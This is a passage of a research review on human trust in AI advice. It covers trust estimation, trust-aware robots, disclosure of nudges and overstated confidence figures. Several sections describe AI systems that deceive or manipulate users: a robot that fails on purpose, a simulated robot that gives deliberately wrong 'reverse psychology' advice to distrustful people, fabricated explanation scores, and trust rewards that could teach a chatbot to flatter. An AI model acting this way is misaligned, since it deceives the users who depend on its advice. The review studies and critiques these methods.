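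The fixed cut-offs are harder to defend outside the experiment. A trust rating of 9 out of 10 may be too high for an AI that is right 71% of the time, but it could be sensible for the painting adviser in the previous section, which was far more accurate than its users. Objections would probably make that adviser's users less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that an assistant should ideally compare trust with its own reliability, and that some mistakes matter more than others. A company that sells an assistant to doctors may worry more about over-reliance, for which it could be liable, than about doctors ignoring good advice.

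### The assistant must first know how much the user trusts it

The experiments measured users' trust in the assistant by asking them to rate it after every problem. Asking did little harm. In a check on the science questions, people who rated their trust got 61.9% of disagreements right, compared with 60.2% for people who didn't. But few people would tolerate rating their trust after every answer from a product they use all day.

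Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried to estimate trust from what had happened so far in the session. One of their five methods keeps a running score, T, that rises when the AI is right and falls when it is wrong:

new T = r × (result) + (1 − r) × (old T)

The result is +1 if the AI was right and −1 if it was wrong, and r sets how much the latest problem counts. For example, if r is 0.3 and the score starts at 0, a correct answer raises the score to 0.3, and a mistake on the next problem lowers it to −0.09. The other methods used the AI's accuracy over the last five problems, the gap between its accuracy and the user's, a running score weighted by the AI's confidence, and a regression model that predicted each change in trust.

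The researchers fitted the methods on 45 sessions and tested them on 30 others. The estimates correlated with people's actual ratings at 0.25 to 0.51. The methods did poorly at detecting the moments that matter most, when trust is low or high. None scored above 0.5 for either on F1, a measure where 1 is perfect detection. A score of 0.5 could mean that half the moments a method flags are false alarms and that it misses half the real ones. An assistant that relied on these estimates would often argue against its own advice to someone who already doubted it.

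A running score fails because it gives the same result for two people who watch the AI make the same mistakes, even if one began the session enthusiastic about AI and the other began it suspicious. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people's expertise, confidence and past experience with AI would be better clues. Records of ordinary conversations may not contain those clues. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that such records contain what users say next but little about what they privately believe or later decide.

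Outside experiments, trust may also have little to do with how reliable the AI is, because people often don't find out which answers were correct. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants who were told which answers were correct followed a language model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the model that was always right persuaded participants 38% of the time, and the one that was always wrong 48%. An assistant therefore couldn't tell from the high trust of a user who gets no feedback whether that trust was justified.

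### When trust becomes something to steer

Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant responds to the user's trust to improve the next decision. A system that plans further ahead can also act now to change how much the user will trust it later. Researchers have studied this kind of planning mostly with robots.

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot had to clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table while a person watched. The person could let the robot pick up each object or step in and do it. The researchers used data from 222 people to model how the robot's successes and failures change trust, and how trust affects the decision to step in. Using this model, the robot moved the bottles first, so that people had seen it succeed before it reached for the glass. In experiments with 201 people online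 and 20 people beside a real robot, participants stepped in less often than with a robot that went straight for the glass.

The same planning method can lead a robot to fail on purpose. The team scored 3 points if the robot moved the glass safely, lost 9 if the robot broke it, and scored nothing if the person stepped in. If the robot succeeds with probability p, letting it try earns 3p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. If p is 50%, letting the robot try loses 3 points on average, but a person who trusts it too much will not step in. Dropping a bottle first loses the team at most the 1 point it would have scored for moving it. The drop therefore raises the team's average score if it increases the chance that the person steps in for the glass by more than about 33 percentage points.

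The robot can't speak, so it warns people by failing on purpose. Failing with bottles misleads people about its skill with them but gives a more accurate idea of its chances with the glass. A system that can talk could say that it often breaks glasses. In the experiments where people intervened less, the robot always succeeded, so those results are not evidence that deliberate failure works on people.

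Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found a more troubling strategy. Their results come entirely from computer simulations, with no human participants. A robot and a simulated person search 15 sites for threats. At each site, the robot scans for danger and advises the person whether to wear protective gear, which is slow to put on but prevents injury. The simulation calculates trust as

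trust = α / (α + β)

where α rises by 10 each time the robot's advice turns out right and β rises by 20 each time it turns out wrong. Mistakes therefore change trust more than successes do.

The probability that the simulated person follows the advice equals their level of trust. The researchers compared two assumptions about what the person does the rest of the time. Under the "disuse" assumption, the person ignores the robot and decides using their own information. Under the "reverse psychology" assumption, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

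When there are only two possible actions, a robot can use reverse psychology to direct someone who always defies it as easily as someone who always obeys it. This also works with partial distrust. A person with α = 50 and β = 100 has a trust of 0.33 and will do the opposite of the robot's advice 67% of the time, so the robot gets the right action more often by giving the wrong advice. When the advice turns out wrong, β rises to 120 and trust falls to 0.29. The person will then do the opposite 71% of the time, which makes wrong advice even more effective at the next site.

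The robot usually gave bad advice when trust was low, not because it was programmed to deceive anyone, but because it calculated that bad advice would lead to the fewest injuries and delays. When trust was close to 0.5, its calculations still favored lowering trust, because mistakes changed trust more than successes did and so brought it to a predictable state sooner. Under the disuse assumption, the manipulation disappeared, because lowering trust only made the person less likely to follow the advice the robot estimated was right.

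To discourage the manipulation, Guo and his co-authors gave the robot a bonus for every action that increased trust. The bonus was about 30 at the first site and shrank almost to zero by the last. With the bonus, the robot gave honest advice in most situations when several sites remained. At the last site it still manipulated a distrustful person, because the bonus was so small and there were no later sites where being trusted would help.

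The bonus lowered scores only a little when trust started high, but more when it started low. The table shows the results when the robot was good at detecting threats and the person actually used reverse psychology. Scores are negative because they count injuries and lost time.

| Starting trust | Reward | Average team score | Average final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Task only | −798 | 0.60 |
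| 0.67 | Task and trust bonus | −801 | 0.63 |
| 0.33 | Task only | −768 | 0.22 |
| 0.33 | Task and trust bonus | −833 | 0.35 |

Honest advice made the team about 8% worse off when trust started low, at least over 15 sites. The argument for accepting that loss is that a person who distrusts a robot may eventually stop using it, which the simulation doesn't include.

Manipulation can also lower the robot's own score if the robot misjudges the person. When the simulated person started with low trust and ignored advice they distrusted, a robot that expected them to do the opposite of what it advised scored −809 and ended with trust at 0.22. A robot that expected to be ignored scored −711 and ended with trust at 0.48. This comparison seems more relevant to most AI advice, because someone who doubts a chatbot can usually look elsewhere or decide alone.

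A follow-up, also a simulation, put a limit on how much task performance the robot could give up for trust. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, give each state of trust a score, Φ, and pay the robot a bonus for moving between states:

bonus = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Here γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When these bonuses are discounted in the same way and added up over N rounds, the scores of all the states between the first and the last cancel out, leaving γ^N × Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state). The starting state is the same whatever the robot does, so the bonus can change the robot's best plan only through the final state. The loss in task performance therefore can't exceed γ^N times the difference between the highest and lowest possible final scores. A designer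 can limit the loss by keeping that difference small.

Limiting lost performance does not guarantee honesty, though. With a small limit, the robot in the simulation still gave misleading advice in many low-trust states. It gave honest advice in most states only when the limit was 10 times larger.

A designer can use the same mathematics to reward a robot for moving the user's trust towards any level. If that level matches the robot's reliability, the result is trust calibration. But the method doesn't require the designer to pick that level, and a company that earns more when people use its product has a reason to pick a higher one.

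Rewarding trust is also safer in these simulations than it would be for a chatbot. The simulated person's trust rises only when the robot's advice is right, so the robot can earn the bonus only by giving correct advice. Real people respond to more than accuracy. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, flattery was the strategy most strongly associated with changing participants' minds. A chatbot rewarded for gaining trust might learn to flatter its users, so a bonus meant to prevent manipulation could encourage it instead.

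Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using a model of users' trust to manipulate them, and recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust. The supporting arguments in their study are a borderline case of manipulation, since GPT-4o had to argue convincingly even for wrong answers. An assistant that gives distrustful users such arguments shows them only one side of the question when they are most sceptical.

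### Changing people's confidence in themselves

Someone who rejects good advice may trust the AI but be too sure of their own answer. Some researchers have therefore tried to adjust people's self-confidence instead of their trust in the AI.

The confidence an AI displays can change how sure people are of their own answers, as in the blood-cell experiment in the previous section. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to make 40 income predictions alone, then 40 with an AI that displayed its confidence, then 40 alone again. People's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's confidence and stayed closer to it after the AI was gone. Telling people immediately whether they were right weakened the effect.

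Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to make people's confidence better match their accuracy before they worked with an AI. They first compared three methods on 241 people who predicted incomes without AI help. One group had to think of reasons why their answer might be wrong, another bet up to 10 imaginary coins on each answer, and a third practised on 20 questions and saw how their confidence compared with their accuracy. A control group got no help with calibration. Thinking of opposing reasons and practising with feedback both improved calibration, but betting did not. People found thinking of opposing reasons more mentally demanding. The control group had the worst calibration, yet they were more satisfied that their confidence was appropriate than the two groups whose calibration improved.

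The researchers then tested the practice session on 117 people who worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time. People who had practised rejected less of its good advice and made more accurate final decisions, but they accepted about as much of its bad advice as before. When they disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to choose whichever answer had the higher confidence. This helped when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right, but when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, they made more mistakes than people who hadn't practised.

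The improvement may have come mostly from people getting better at predicting incomes, rather than from better confidence. The practice session gave them 20 extra questions with the correct answers, and it made them more accurate even before they saw any advice. Their first answers were right 78% of the time, which already beat the AI, and seeing its advice brought no statistically significant further gain. That would still be a useful result, and the practice required no false or hidden information.

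Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, propose setting people's confidence at whatever level would lead to the best decision, even if it doesn't match their accuracy. They asked 121 people to read short summaries of companies' calls with investors and predict whether share prices would rise or fall. The table shows how often participants switched to an AI's prediction when it differed from their first answer.

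| AI's prediction | People with low confidence | People with high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 41.2% | 27.9% |
| Wrong | 43.2% | 20.9% |

The researchers' estimate from these figures that shaping confidence could improve performance by nearly 50% is misleading. It comes from the relative differences between the columns (47.6% for correct predictions and 51.6% for wrong ones), which measure how often people switched, not how many decisions they got right. The researchers didn't raise or lower anyone's confidence to see whether their decisions improved. People may also have felt confident about some companies and unsure about others, so changing their confidence might not change their behaviour by the same amount.

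The proposal to adjust people's self-confidence has a more basic problem. People with low self-confidence accepted the AI's wrong predictions about as often as its correct ones, so lowering confidence would lead people to accept more of both. To get the full benefit, the system would have to lower people's confidence when its prediction was right and raise it when its prediction was wrong. But a system that knew its prediction was wrong would do better to correct it. Without that knowledge, the system could still raise the confidence of people who are usually more accurate than the AI and lower the confidence of those who are usually less accurate. Like overstating or understating the AI's confidence, this would change how much people rely on the AI overall, and it has the same limits.

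The system would also need to know how confident each person was. The researchers' models used people's characteristics and the text of the summary to tell high confidence from low, and were right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To change people's confidence, the researchers suggest rewriting the summaries in a more positive or negative tone while keeping the facts the same. People were more confident after reading positive or negative versions than neutral ones, but the correlation between the strength of the tone and their confidence was only 0.22. A rewritten summary could also change whether people expect the share price to rise or fall, so an investor might become more confident in a worse prediction.

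## Do people notice a hidden adjustment, and does telling them remove the benefit?

Overstated confidence changes people's decisions because they believe the displayed figure. If they notice the overstatement, or someone tells them about it, the benefit may disappear. Experiments suggest that people rarely notice. The effect of finding out depends on the kind of adjustment. People often stick with a pre-selected option after learning that it was meant to influence them, but they trust an AI's predictions less after learning that its confidence figures are wrong.

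### People rarely notice on their own

Many AI systems explain a recommendation by scoring how much each piece of information contributed to it. A system that predicts incomes might show that someone's education counted strongly towards a high income and their short working week counted slightly against it. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, replaced these scores with ones designed to lead people to better decisions. They trained a model on 272 people's responses to recommendations and explanations. For each case, they chose a target answer by combining the AI's prediction with people's independent judgements, then searched for the scores that the model predicted would lead a user to that answer.

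The search started from random numbers and did not use the AI's actual reasoning. The only constraint was that the sum of the scores still had to favour the AI's recommendation. The scores needn't have had any connection with the AI's real reasons, so people who saw them were not getting a helpful selection of those reasons.

The altered explanations made people more accurate at predicting incomes, predicting whether defendants would reoffend and spotting biased text. They made no significant difference on the fourth task, spotting toxic text, where people with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time. The same technique can steer people towards worse decisions. Li and Yin recruited the people who saw the helpful explanations in a separate round, so differences between the groups could account for some of the gain, although the analysis adjusted for age, education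 and several other characteristics.

Participants rated the altered explanations about the same as ordinary ones for usefulness, transparency and how well they matched their own reasoning. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect anything abnormal. The evidence is indirect, since nobody asked participants whether the explanations seemed wrong, and each person saw only one kind, so they couldn't compare the two. The ratings also suggest that people didn't notice the benefit, because the altered explanations led them to better decisions but were rated about as useful as the ordinary ones.

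In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In their first experiment, 126 people decided whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's stated confidence averaged 70% for a third of the participants (well calibrated), 80% for another third (overconfident) and 60% for the rest (underconfident). After 10 practice photos, participants had to choose which of the three described their AI. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one chose correctly, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Most people in both groups thought their AI was well calibrated.

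Participants had little chance of noticing the adjustment, because the researchers didn't tell them which answers were right and so they couldn't check the AI's confidence figures. Even knowing the correct answers wouldn't have helped much. An AI that is right 80% of the time will get 7 or fewer out of 10 photos right about a third of the time, so a score of 7 is weak evidence of overconfidence. It takes about 80 answers to clearly distinguish a gap of 10 percentage points from chance. People in Li and Steyvers's dot experiment learned faster than that, but under unusually easy conditions.

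Drivers in a virtual-reality experiment also seemed not to notice false signals. In *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, 24 people aged 21 to 27 turned left across the path of an automated car. The car displayed a red arrow if it was going first and a green one if it was yielding, but half the drivers didn't know that the display could be false. They rated their trust in the display at 8.3 out of 10 when it was always accurate and 8.1 when it sometimes showed the opposite of what the car then did. This group had only 12 drivers, and some may have noticed without changing the average much.

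### An unnoticed distortion can still do harm

After the practice photos, participants in Li and colleagues' experiment judged 30 more, giving their own answer before they saw the AI's. Advice from the well-calibrated AI raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for the overconfident AI and 6.5 for the underconfident one. Yet the three groups reported similar levels of trust.

The paper's rates of rejected advice need careful reading. By its measure, people failed to adopt 73% of correct advice even from the well-calibrated AI, but this counts every photo the AI got right, including those where the person had already given the same answer. Numbers of photos are easier to interpret. With the well-calibrated AI, people corrected an average of 5.7 mistakes by switching to its answer, but gave up 2.1 correct answers. With the overconfident AI, they corrected 5.6 mistakes and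 gave up 3.5 correct answers. With the underconfident AI, they corrected 3.5 and gave up 1.5.

Overstated confidence therefore had no benefit here to offset its harm, unlike in Vodrahalli and colleagues' main experiment, where the AI was far more accurate than its users. People working alone were right on 65% of these photos, only 5 points below the AI. By the earlier formula for pushing people towards an AI, making them 20 percentage points more likely to switch would have raised their accuracy by about 1 point. Instead, the push led them to accept more bad advice but no more good advice, possibly because there was little good advice left to accept. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would have started out wrong on about 7 of the 21 photos that the AI got right, and with the well-calibrated AI they were already switching on 5.7.

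### Telling people that the figure is wrong

Li and colleagues ran a second experiment with another 126 people. Before the practice photos, they told each group whether its AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and explained the term with an example. Participants had to spend at least 10 seconds on the explanation and tick a box to confirm they understood it. They also learned the correct answer after each practice photo, and the AI's overall accuracy at the end of the practice.

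About three quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI could now describe it correctly (74% for the overconfident AI and 76% for the underconfident one). The other quarter couldn't, even though they had read the answer minutes earlier. A notice in the terms of service would presumably reach far fewer people.

The table shows how people's answers changed over the 30 photos in each experiment. The figures are averages calculated from the rates in the paper, assuming that anyone who changed an answer switched to the AI's. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

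| AI's stated confidence | Told about it? | Mistakes corrected | Right answers lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (70%) | No | 5.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Accurate (70%) | Yes | 5.7 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Overstated (80%) | No | 5.6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Overstated (80%) | Yes | 4.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Understated (60%) | No | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Understated (60%) | Yes | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

People who knew that the AI was overconfident lost half as many right answers to its mistakes as before, but they also accepted less of its good advice, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. People with the underconfident AI had learned that it was better than it claimed, but they followed it only slightly more, and the change was not statistically significant.

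Trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale among people with the overconfident AI, and from 5.0 to 4.4 among those with the underconfident one. The predictions were right 70% of the time in every group. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI much as they would a coworker, seeing overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the warning, because the same people also got feedback on their answers. Feedback alone probably doesn't explain the result, though, since the group with the well-calibrated AI also got it and their trust hardly changed. A more serious limitation for anyone designing an adjustment is that the researchers presented the wrong confidence figures as a flaw in the AI, not as a change somebody had made to help, and the changed figures didn't help. People might react better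 to a well-meant change, or they might resent it more.

The example in the warning may also have led people to overcorrect. It described an overconfident AI that claimed 90% confidence but was right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, while the real gap was 10. Someone who subtracted 20 points from every figure would have treated an AI that was right 70% of the time as if it were right 60% of the time. This could explain why people rejected too much advice from the overconfident AI, but not how they responded to the underconfident AI, since the same error would have made them rely on it too much.

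Warning drivers about false signals also had drawbacks. In the virtual-reality experiment, the 12 drivers who knew the display might mislead them rated their trust in it at 5.2 out of 10 when all its signals were true, compared with 8.3 for the other drivers. They and the automated car also took longer to get past each other than with no display.

The warning didn't make the drivers less safe. Among unwarned drivers, the average gap between the two cars passing the point where their paths crossed was 2.8 seconds with no display, 3.27 seconds with a truthful display and 3.4 seconds with one that sometimes gave false information, so most of the improvement came from having a display at all. Warned drivers kept about the same gap as unwarned drivers when the display sometimes gave false information, and a larger gap when it was truthful, probably because wary drivers leave more room.

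The case for lying to drivers comes from a mathematical model. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* fitted the model to 484 left turns at a junction in Shanghai and found 40 in which a false signal would have widened the gap between the cars. In 28 of these, the automated car would signal that it was yielding and then go first. According to the model, the driver would wait anyway, and would brake harder because they expected the other car to be slow. The benefit depends on the driver waiting despite the signal, because a driver who turned would enter the path of a car that wasn't stopping.

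### Disclosed defaults often keep working

Research on nudges is more encouraging about disclosure. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing options or adding financial incentives. The most studied kind is a default, an option that applies unless the person picks another. The philosopher Luc Bovens argued that defaults tend to work best when people are unaware of them. If so, governments and designers would have to choose between being open and being effective.

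Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested this with hypothetical forms on which people record the medical care they would want if they were dying and couldn't speak for themselves. The participants were Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers. For five treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes, some forms had comfort already selected and others had life extension. The researchers told half the participants about the defaults before they filled in the form and the rest afterwards. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing selected. The table shows how often people chose comfort.

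| When people learned of the default | Comfort pre-selected | Life extension pre-selected | Effect of the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Before choosing | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| After choosing, then chose again on a blank form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

Loewenstein and colleagues emphasise that the default still worked after they disclosed it, but it lost more than two fifths of its effect. The loss depended on which default people were given. About 80% of participants said their overall goal was comfort. When the default matched that goal, disclosure didn't reduce the share who chose comfort, and may have raised it slightly. When the default went against it, disclosure raised the share who chose comfort by 11 points. People seem to have used the disclosure mainly to escape a default that didn't suit them. If so, disclosure does little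 to weaken a default that is in someone's interest, and helps them avoid one that isn't. The experiment had no group without a default in its first round, so this remains an interpretation.

The warning was also stronger than most real ones would be. Participants learned from it that others had been given the opposite default, so they couldn't take their own as expert advice. A hospital that explained why it had pre-selected comfort-focused care might lose less of the effect, or none.

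Telling people about a default also did little to weaken its effect when real money was at stake. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) gave 498 students €10 each and let them donate some of it to a climate fund, which bought carbon permits to keep companies from using them. Students gave more when the screen offered a pre-selected donation of €8. Some of the students who saw this default also read that it might influence their decision, that its purpose was to encourage higher donations, or both. None of these messages significantly changed the effect of the default. In a 2016 working paper, when they had run fewer than half of the sessions, Bruns and colleagues called the result for the first message somewhat inconclusive.

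Disclosure sometimes even strengthens a default. In *Nudging*, an experiment with 623 people, more participants followed a default when the researchers disclosed it, although the effect differed between people who decided quickly and those who took their time. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) found that disclosing online defaults in advance made people more likely to follow them. A review of 87 tests, summarised by the University of Pennsylvania, found that disclosure made nudges more effective in 38% of cases and made no difference in 60%. Explaining how the nudge worked was the only part of a disclosure that seemed to help.

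Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 results from 23 publications. On average, people were more likely to do what a nudge encouraged when they knew about it, and disclosure had no overall effect on how they perceived the nudge. But defaults accounted for 88% of the results, and all but two of the publications reported experiments done online or in a laboratory. Disclosure also had no significant effect in either direction in the studies that included a group with no nudge, which are the ones that can measure how much of a nudge's effect survives. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, raises methodological objections to the common conclusion that disclosure leaves the results of nudges unchanged.

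### Why disclosure affects defaults and confidence figures differently

A default can influence people without giving them a false belief. It saves them effort and gives them a starting point for thinking about the choice, and it still does both after they learn that somebody chose it on purpose. Saving effort can't be the whole explanation, because in the end-of-life experiment the default on the first form still had an effect of 11 points when people had to fill in a blank one. The first form may have changed how they thought about the treatments.

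An overstated confidence figure changes a decision only if the person believes it, and disclosure gives them a reason not to. If the painting assistant explains that its 80% means 60%, the user will decide based on 60%, as they would have without the adjustment. If the assistant admits that it overstates its confidence but doesn't say by how much, the user can no longer tell strong advice from weak.

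If this is the reason, an adjustment that gives people true information should still work after it is disclosed, even though it isn't a default, because it doesn't depend on a falsehood. One experiment supports this. *Should I tell you or should I not?* tested a nudge that gave people in Germany information about organ donation, and found no evidence that disclosing the nudge made it less effective.

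Telling people that a number was altered to make it more accurate should also leave the benefit intact, but the evidence is mixed. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied 103 people on an online course who graded one another's essays. Software then corrected the grades for harsh, generous and careless graders. Earlier research had found that such corrections made grades about 30% more accurate. One group read only that the result was their grade from their peers, which hid the correction. A second group read that the software had adjusted the grade for bias and accuracy. A third group also saw the original grades and how the software had changed them. The table shows people's trust in the grading on a scale from 0 to 6.

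| What people learned | Grade well below their own estimate | Grade close to their own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the correction | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| How the software corrected grades | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The same, plus the original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among people with disappointing grades, those who knew about the correction trusted the grading more than those who didn't. This fits Kizilcec's argument that people will accept a bad result from a procedure they consider just, since the message about the correction gave them a reason to think the grade was fairer than a plain average. The benefit vanished among those who also saw the original grades. The extra figures may have confused them, or turned their attention from the fairness of the procedure back to the grade itself. Similarly, in a university class that inspired the experiment, students calmed down when the instructor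 promised to correct for harsh markers, then became upset again when they saw their grades before and after the correction.

These results are fragile because each group had only 30 to 39 people before the split by grade, and the study measured what people reported, not whether they disputed their grades or left the course. Kizilcec treats trust among people with satisfactory grades as unaffected by the messages, but it was about half a point lower among those who read about the correction. That difference accounts for roughly two fifths of the narrowing in the gap between satisfied and disappointed students. Telling everyone may therefore reassure people who are unhappy with a result but lower trust among some who had no complaint.

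The explanation fits the underconfident AI least well. People who learned that the AI was better than it claimed trusted its predictions less. If disclosure had affected only how they read the number, they would have adjusted its figures upward and followed it more. Similarly, drivers warned that the display was sometimes false became wary of its true signals too. Disclosure can evidently damage trust in the system as well as in the figure it displays. Defaults may avoid this because a pre-selected option isn't a claim about the world, so disclosing it doesn't reveal that its source has been wrong or dishonest.

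Hiding an adjustment avoids these problems only until somebody reveals it, and people may then also be angry that nobody told them. Adjustments that don't rely on a false figure, such as human-aligned calibration, are easier to disclose in advance.

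## What happens to trust when adjusted information keeps turning out wrong?

Users can discover on their own that a system's figures are wrong if they find out how its advice turned out. People rarely notice that an AI is miscalibrated when they never learn the correct answers, but someone who checks the weather forecast in the morning usually knows by evening whether it rained. If advice labeled "80%" keeps turning out right only 60% of the time, users may learn to read the figure differently or stop trusting the system altogether.

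### A run of confident mistakes

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then found out whether they had won. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could know the answers or look them up.

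For most of the game, the AI's confidence was a very good guide to whether its answer was right. The AI was right 70% of the time, with confidence between 45% and 85% when right and between 20% and 55% when wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues call these answers calibrated, although strictly they weren't, because every answer with confidence above 55% was right. Someone who accepted every answer with at least 45% confidence and rejected the rest would have judged about 91% of all answers correctly.

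The control group saw only answers of this kind. A second group saw 10 of them, then five wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more ordinary ones. The second group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 in the control group, and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 89%. After the five mistakes, the second group earned 4.0 cents per question and the control group earned 5.2, even though both were seeing equally good advice.

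A third group saw five right answers with confidence between 10% and 40% instead of the confident mistakes. Their bets fell much less, so understated confidence did less damage to trust. But it cost them almost as much money, as they earned only 4.2 cents per question afterwards. The second group's losses could have come from the wrong answers or from the misleading confidence figures. The third group's five answers were all right, so their losses show that misleading figures can do harm on their own.

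Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident mistakes. The table shows what happened afterwards, with earnings counted from question 19 onwards.

| Confident mistakes | Earnings per question | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3¢ | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
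| 1 | 4.8¢ | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.0¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 4.0¢ | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 3.7¢ | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 2.9¢ | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single mistake had no statistically significant effect on bets. Bets fell as the number of mistakes rose to five, then levelled off, while earnings kept falling. People who saw nine mistakes later got much better at judging the AI's answers, but they hardly raised their bets. They seem not to have regained the confidence to act on those judgments. Each group had only 27 to 39 people, so small differences between rows mean little.

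People also came to distrust the AI on other kinds of question. When it made confident mistakes only in maths or only in trivia, bets on that subject fell by 0.94 cents and bets on the other subject fell by 0.53 cents. A painting assistant that overstates its confidence only on hard paintings could therefore lose some of its influence on easy ones, where it reports its actual confidence.

A mild adjustment would rarely produce five confident mistakes in a row. If advice is right 60% of the time, five pieces in a row will all be wrong only about 1% of the time. An assistant that displays 80% confidence in such advice would mix its mistakes with right answers, which might damage trust less or just take longer to do the same damage. The game also lasted about seven minutes, so the experiment can't show how long distrust persists outside it. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps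 between uses might weaken the effect.

They also explain why their results don't contradict the gains Vodrahalli and colleagues got from overstated confidence. The two experiments had different designs, and the earlier one didn't test how miscalibration affects people over time. Overstatement could therefore improve someone's first decisions but make later ones worse.

### How users learn to discount a figure

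Suppose the painting assistant displays 80% whenever its answer has a 60% chance of being right, and a user follows its advice only if they think it is at least 70% likely to be right. At first, the user takes the 80% at face value and follows the advice. If they find out the correct period after each painting, their estimate of how often an "80%" answer is right will move towards 60%.

A simple model treats the user's initial faith in the figure as if it came from k earlier cases, in which 80% of the advice was right. After n real cases, in which 60% was right, the user believes that the advice is right with probability

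belief = (0.8k + 0.6n) / (k + n)

The table compares a user whose initial faith is weak (k = 10) with one whose faith is strong (k = 100).

| Paintings checked | Weak initial faith | Strong initial faith |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 70% | 78% |
| 50 | 63% | 73% |
| 100 | 62% | 70% |

The first user stops following the advice soon after the 10th painting and the second soon after the 100th. By then the adjustment no longer works for them, but it still influences new users. A company that tested it only on new users would measure a benefit that its regular users no longer get.

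The designer could respond by displaying 95%, but users can learn to discount that too, and the figure can't go much higher. Returning to honest figures would also mislead users at first, because someone who has learned to subtract 20 points would read 60% as 40% and take it as advice to choose the other period.

How much users lose in the long run depends on the kind of overstatement. If each true probability has its own displayed figure, as with Vodrahalli and colleagues' function, an experienced user can in principle work out the true probability from the displayed one. This isn't possible if the assistant displays 95% for every answer. If half of those answers have a 60% chance of being right and half have a 90% chance, users will learn from experience that answers marked 95% are right about 75% of the time, but they won't be able to tell from the figure which answers are more reliable.

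Li and Steyvers's dot experiment found that people can learn to discount an overconfident AI, but the betting game suggests that their earlier experience with the AI also affects how much they trust it. When Dhuliawala and colleagues predicted people's bets from the AI's current confidence alone, their error averaged 2.9 cents, hardly better than the 3.2 cents from making the same guess every time. Adding each person's earlier bets and results reduced the error to 2.0 cents. Some of that improvement must come from people who bet high or low throughout, but it fits the finding that bets stayed low long after the AI's stated confidence had become reliable again.

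Feedback might also make the adjustment unnecessary. Users who see that advice given with 60% confidence beats their own guesses on hard paintings could decide to follow it. An unadjusted display would let them learn this without first learning a false confidence scale.

### Overstated chances of rain

Weather forecasts are a good test of discounting because people see them every day and can easily check them. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 14 months of forecasts for 42 US locations with the rain and snow that fell. When The Weather Channel forecast a 20% chance of precipitation for the same day, precipitation fell only 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

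Bickel and Kim suggest that this was a side effect of the channel's software, though it looks like deliberate caution, since people may mind getting wet unexpectedly more than carrying an umbrella they don't need. The channel's forecasters changed a verbal description, such as "partly cloudy", and software then adjusted the probabilities to match. The software counted anything up to 29% as a dry forecast, and seems to have treated all the figures in that range as nearly equivalent.

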